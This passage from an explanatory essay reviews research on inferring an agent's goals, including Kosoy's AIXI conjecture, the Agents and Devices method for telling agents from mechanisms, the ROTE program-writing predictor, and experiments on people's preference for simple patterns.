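It is also unclear how precisely a policy determines its goal. Kosoy expects no stable answer for a rock, but hopes for one as a policy's score grows. She conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two utility functions, the functions must be equivalent up to local changes of scale. She has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form, though other versions might hold. Even if one does, an assistant may be able to identify an agent's goal exactly only when the agent already pursues it perfectly and needs no help. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred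 goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it better.

### Agents and devices

A simpler question is whether a system is worth describing as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can explain a system by its mechanism or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice into a calculation. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a wish to reach the ground, because the wish would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. Describing a neural network that plays Go as a mechanism takes an enormous list of numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes very few words.

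The observer starts with even odds between two mixtures. One contains devices, which map inputs directly to outputs. The other contains agents, each of which has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer then calculates the probability of the observed actions under each mixture and applies Bayes' rule.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The experimenters chose the paths themselves. The table converts the likelihoods of these paths to bits, and fewer bits mean a better explanation.

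| Path | As a device | As an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 | Device |

One path to the balloon took almost twice as long as necessary but was still classified as an agent's, because the balloon was difficult to reach by simple reactions. A system that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an observer might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls.

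For the path that changed direction, the agent explanation took 44 bits only because the observer allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal, it took 133 bits, and the observer would have favoured the device explanation. For the random moves, neither explanation was any good, since listing 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits. The observer still gave the device explanation a probability of 92 per cent, because the calculation compares only these two kinds of explanation.

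The mixture of agents includes some that avoid the best action at nearly every step. A system that always moved away from the red balloon could therefore count as an agent that wants to reach it and almost always fails. This is a small version of the problem with negated rewards.

The method also has a problem if the devices include all programs, because one of them then contains a planner and a goal and behaves exactly like the agent. Describing the agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, for the planner. If this number is 20, the odds in favour of an agent can never rise much above a million to one, however long the observer watches. Mindermann and Armstrong's first empty explanation relies on the same fact.

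Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for the devices, which penalizes a device for the time it spends planning. But the agents in the other mixture have no such penalty, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty for each bit of an agent's goal. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on how the observer penalizes computation, which they accept because they regard agency as relative to the observer.

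*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method had been tested only in small grids, and attempts a related one in more complex environments. It also examines a policy's internal workings, which gives the observer evidence that is not available from behaviour alone.

### Short programs as models of other people

An observer who needs only predictions can skip goals altogether. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Its method, ROTE, works in four steps:

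1. A language model sees a record of what someone did, sometimes after first summarising it in words.
2. It writes many short Python programs that might have produced the behaviour.
3. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits, allowing for occasional deviations, and can replace unlikely programs with new ones.
4. The most probable programs run from the current situation, and their weighted predictions give the next action.

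The main test used a grid world with walls and coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block towards a corner, and recorded 100 runs of each. Ten people also acted out the scripts from descriptions. The table gives the accuracy of predictions about ten actions ahead, using each method's best result across three language models. Random guessing among the six actions would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

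| Method | Scripted agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Asking a language model for the next action | 34% | 18% |
| Inferring beliefs and goals (AutoToM) | 20% | 16% |

ROTE also did better than a neural network trained to imitate the behaviour. But the comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against inferring goals. AutoToM scored zero, far below chance, with two of the three language models, which suggests that these small models could not carry out the method.

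ROTE's first prediction is slower than asking a language model directly because ROTE has to write the programs first. Later predictions take much less computation because the programs only have to run again. After ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps on one map, its programs also predicted the agent's next ten actions on a new map more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than on the original map.

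The researchers also compared ROTE with 25 people, who watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. They describe ROTE's accuracy in predicting human behaviour as human-level, but people were much better at predicting behaviour in some tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was better in some repetitive tasks. Unlike ROTE, the people had seen three example runs beforehand.

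In a household simulator, ROTE again did better than the other methods at predicting which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next. Forcing its programs into a strict list of states and transitions had little effect on predictions for the scripted agents but made them significantly worse in the simulator.

In both environments, shorter programs were associated with more accurate predictions, although ROTE did not use length to weight programs. The paper presents this as support for Occam's razor. The support is limited because the instructions asked for concise code and, in the grid world, short scripts had produced the behaviour, so a correct program was likely to be short. Program length also varied with the number of candidates, so having more programs to choose from may explain part of the improvement in accuracy.

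### Whether people prefer short descriptions

In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu studied which patterns people expect. Participants moved through mazes by choosing left, right or up at each step. One hidden path was correct, and participants lost a life for each wrong choice. In the first two experiments, a path consisted of two blocks of four moves, arranged in a pattern such as ABABABAB. Participants who found the pattern could use it to predict the path.

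The first experiment had 66 participants, who knew about the blocks and had only 20 seconds per maze in half of the rounds. The second had 59 participants, who were not told about the blocks and had unlimited time. The third had 60 participants and used paths without blocks, in which each move followed the previous one about as often as before.

The team compared several measures of simplicity by how well they predicted participants' accuracy. One was description length, measured as the length of the shortest expression for the path in a small formal language. Another, called fragment simplicity, counts the repetitions and mirror symmetries in every part of a sequence. After AABAB, for example, adding A gives a score of 7 and adding B gives 6. Calculating this score doesn't require searching for the shortest description.

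Fragment simplicity predicted accuracy best in all three experiments. In the first, the shortest expression was the second-best predictor, and adding it to the best model did not improve the predictions. Participants also tended to choose moves that continued the path more simply, even when the researchers controlled for repeating the last block.

Time pressure reduced accuracy from 74 to 69 per cent and made participants rely less on the blocks, but it did not reduce their preference for simple patterns. Participants with a stronger preference for simple patterns of blocks also chose between blocks faster. These results make it unlikely that participants were searching through many descriptions for the shortest, since time pressure should impair such a search.

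In the third experiment, participants still preferred simple sequences, although the paths had no blocks to discover. The preference weakened during each maze but did not fade over successive mazes. Participants' average accuracy was 58 per cent, lower than that of a simulation that used only the true frequencies of the moves. The simplicity preference may not be the cause of this lower accuracy, because participants with a stronger preference were no less accurate.

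These results favour a bounded form of Occam's razor over a search for the shortest program, at least in this task. They do not rule out description length in general, since a ranking by fragment simplicity also corresponds to some code. Rubino and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people think of simple patterns first or think of many and then choose a simple one.

Evidence about people also supports only limited conclusions about agents in general. It shows that an agent short on time can have a preference for simplicity that takes little computation to apply, but not that every capable agent needs one. People may have acquired their preference in a world where patterns often repeat, and an agent with a different history or more computing power might have a different one.

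The experiments also rely on the normative assumption that participants wanted the money they were paid for each remaining life. This assumption lets Rubino and colleagues call it a bias when a participant chooses a simple continuation and loses a life. Without it, the choice might not be a mistake, because the participant may enjoy regular patterns enough to give up part of the payment.
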